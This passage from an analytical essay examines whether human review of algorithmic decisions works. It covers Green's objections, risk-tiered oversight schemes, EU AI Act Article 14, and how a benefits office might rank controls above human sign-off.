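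Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies require, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and so accept bad advice and reject good advice. Walter cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants failed to identify and improve incorrect recommendations.

The second objection is that the policies protect the agencies that adopt them. If critics complain that a risk score is inaccurate, the agency can reply that an official makes the final decision. This reply makes it easier to keep using the score without improving it, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. On this view, a useless review is worse than none, because without it the agency would have had to defend the algorithm on its merits.

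The second objection depends on the first. If officials did catch most of the errors, the agency's reassurance would be honest.

Green proposes moving responsibility from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show empirical evidence for any human oversight it planned. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved. In the hierarchy's terms, the agency would have to consider elimination first. The evidence requirement matches the audit's fifth question.

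One reply is that Green's first objection is too general. Clinicians who checked notes from speech-recognition software removed most of the significant errors, because the errors were common and the clinicians remembered the conversation. Green studied policies for government algorithms, and evidence about people judging a risk score may not apply to someone checking a payment date. This reply weakens the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but it doesn't weaken the proposal, because an agency with good evidence that its reviewers catch errors could present that evidence.

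Gaube and colleagues, citing Green, accept that people are sometimes unable to oversee AI, but they still see oversight as a useful layer of protection against risks that technical safeguards don't remove. They distinguish three levels of success, in increasing order of difficulty: a person can take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, detect its errors, or work with it to do better than either would alone. Policies often don't specify which level they require. A caseworker who takes over claims that the software has referred to a person has a much easier job than one who has to find mistakes in claims it has processed with high confidence.

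The proposal also faces practical objections. Public approval takes time, and the delay hurts people waiting for a decision on their benefits. The approval process is itself an administrative control, so officials could copy justifications from one application to the next, and the public meeting could become as much of a formality as the signature it was supposed to replace. A small agency may also lack the staff to run a proper trial, although most offices could manage a test with 200 drafts.

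Walter applied similar reasoning to the EU's draft law, and wrote that it took no account of human error in supervising AI. That was too strong, since Laux and Ruschemeier trace the wording on automation bias to the draft of April 2021. A narrower criticism still holds, because Article 14 of the final act addresses the risk of overseers relying too heavily on a machine by calling for them to be aware of it, whereas Green and Walter would ask for proof that the oversight works.

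### Schemes that match human involvement to risk

Many organisations sort their uses of AI by risk and require more human involvement as the risk rises. *AI and Human Oversight* sets out a clear version. It rates how strongly a model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be, combines the two into a level of risk, and assigns a human role to each level. It works through three examples:

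| Use of AI | Model's influence | Consequence of error | Overall risk | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving bank loans | High | High | High | A loan officer has the final say and can pause the system |
| Predicting which students may struggle | High | Medium | Medium-high | A counsellor or teacher reviews each prediction before acting |
| Scheduling clinic appointments | Medium | Low | Low to medium | Staff monitor the system and step in when something goes wrong |

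This is a sensible way to ration people's time. But if human involvement is the only thing that increases with risk, the most serious hazards get more of a control that sits near the bottom of the hierarchy, and the scheme doesn't require a stronger one.

The way the scheme measures risk makes this worse. Errors that are hard to detect before they do harm raise the consequence rating, and a higher rating calls for closer human review. So the scheme can rely most on reviewers for the errors they are least likely to notice. A letter that misreads a medical report would get more review than one with an obvious arithmetic mistake, although software could catch the arithmetic mistake and the reviewer may well miss the misreading.

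Human review can also be too slow. *AI and Human Oversight* recommends that self-driving vehicles handle everyday navigation themselves, but that a person confirm safety-critical manoeuvres such as collision avoidance, or keep strict authority over them. If the person took a second and a half to confirm, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour would cover roughly 42 metres before it began to brake. Automatic braking is valuable because it acts without waiting for a person, so adding a review step would turn a good engineering control into an administrative one. The paper acknowledges elsewhere that human review can cause harmful delays in emergencies.

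Governments have also used tiers. Green quotes the 2021 wording of a Canadian directive on automated decisions, which required a person to make the final decision in cases with the greatest impact.

Defenders of these schemes can answer that human review is not meant to be the only safeguard. *AI and Human Oversight* also recommends technical, procedural and organisational controls, and fail-safes for decisions with serious consequences. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as one layer in a larger system of risk management, and say that it cannot address every risk. Article 14 is likewise one safeguard among several, because the provider's other duties apply whether or not a person is overseeing the system.

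This defence works well for the EU act, where Article 9 spells out the other duties, but less well for a scheme that mentions other controls without assigning them to tiers. The three worked examples above specify only what the person does. A manager who applied the chart to bank loans would know that a loan officer must have the final say, but not whether the software should block a refusal that is based on a missing income figure.

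A further defence is that human involvement at the highest tier means more than checking. The loan officer is supposed to weigh circumstances missing from the model's input, such as a recent change of job, and to control when the bank uses the model. If officers really decide each case, the model's output is only advice and the hazard is smaller, which is a form of substitution. Whether they do is a question of fact. In the example itself, the model's influence on loan decisions is rated as high, and an officer who agrees with the model in 99 cases out of 100 may be judging each case or just signing off on the model's output.

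A tier scheme can follow the ranking by setting a minimum level of control for each level of risk, with review added on top. In the benefits office, appointment reminders might need only an occasional audit. Letters that state an amount would go out only after software had matched the amount to the case record. For refusals, software would prevent the model from drafting anything until a caseworker had decided the claim. Most of Draft One's early customers lifted its limit on serious cases, and the benefits office would be tempted to do the same for refusals if those letters took its caseworkers the longest to write.
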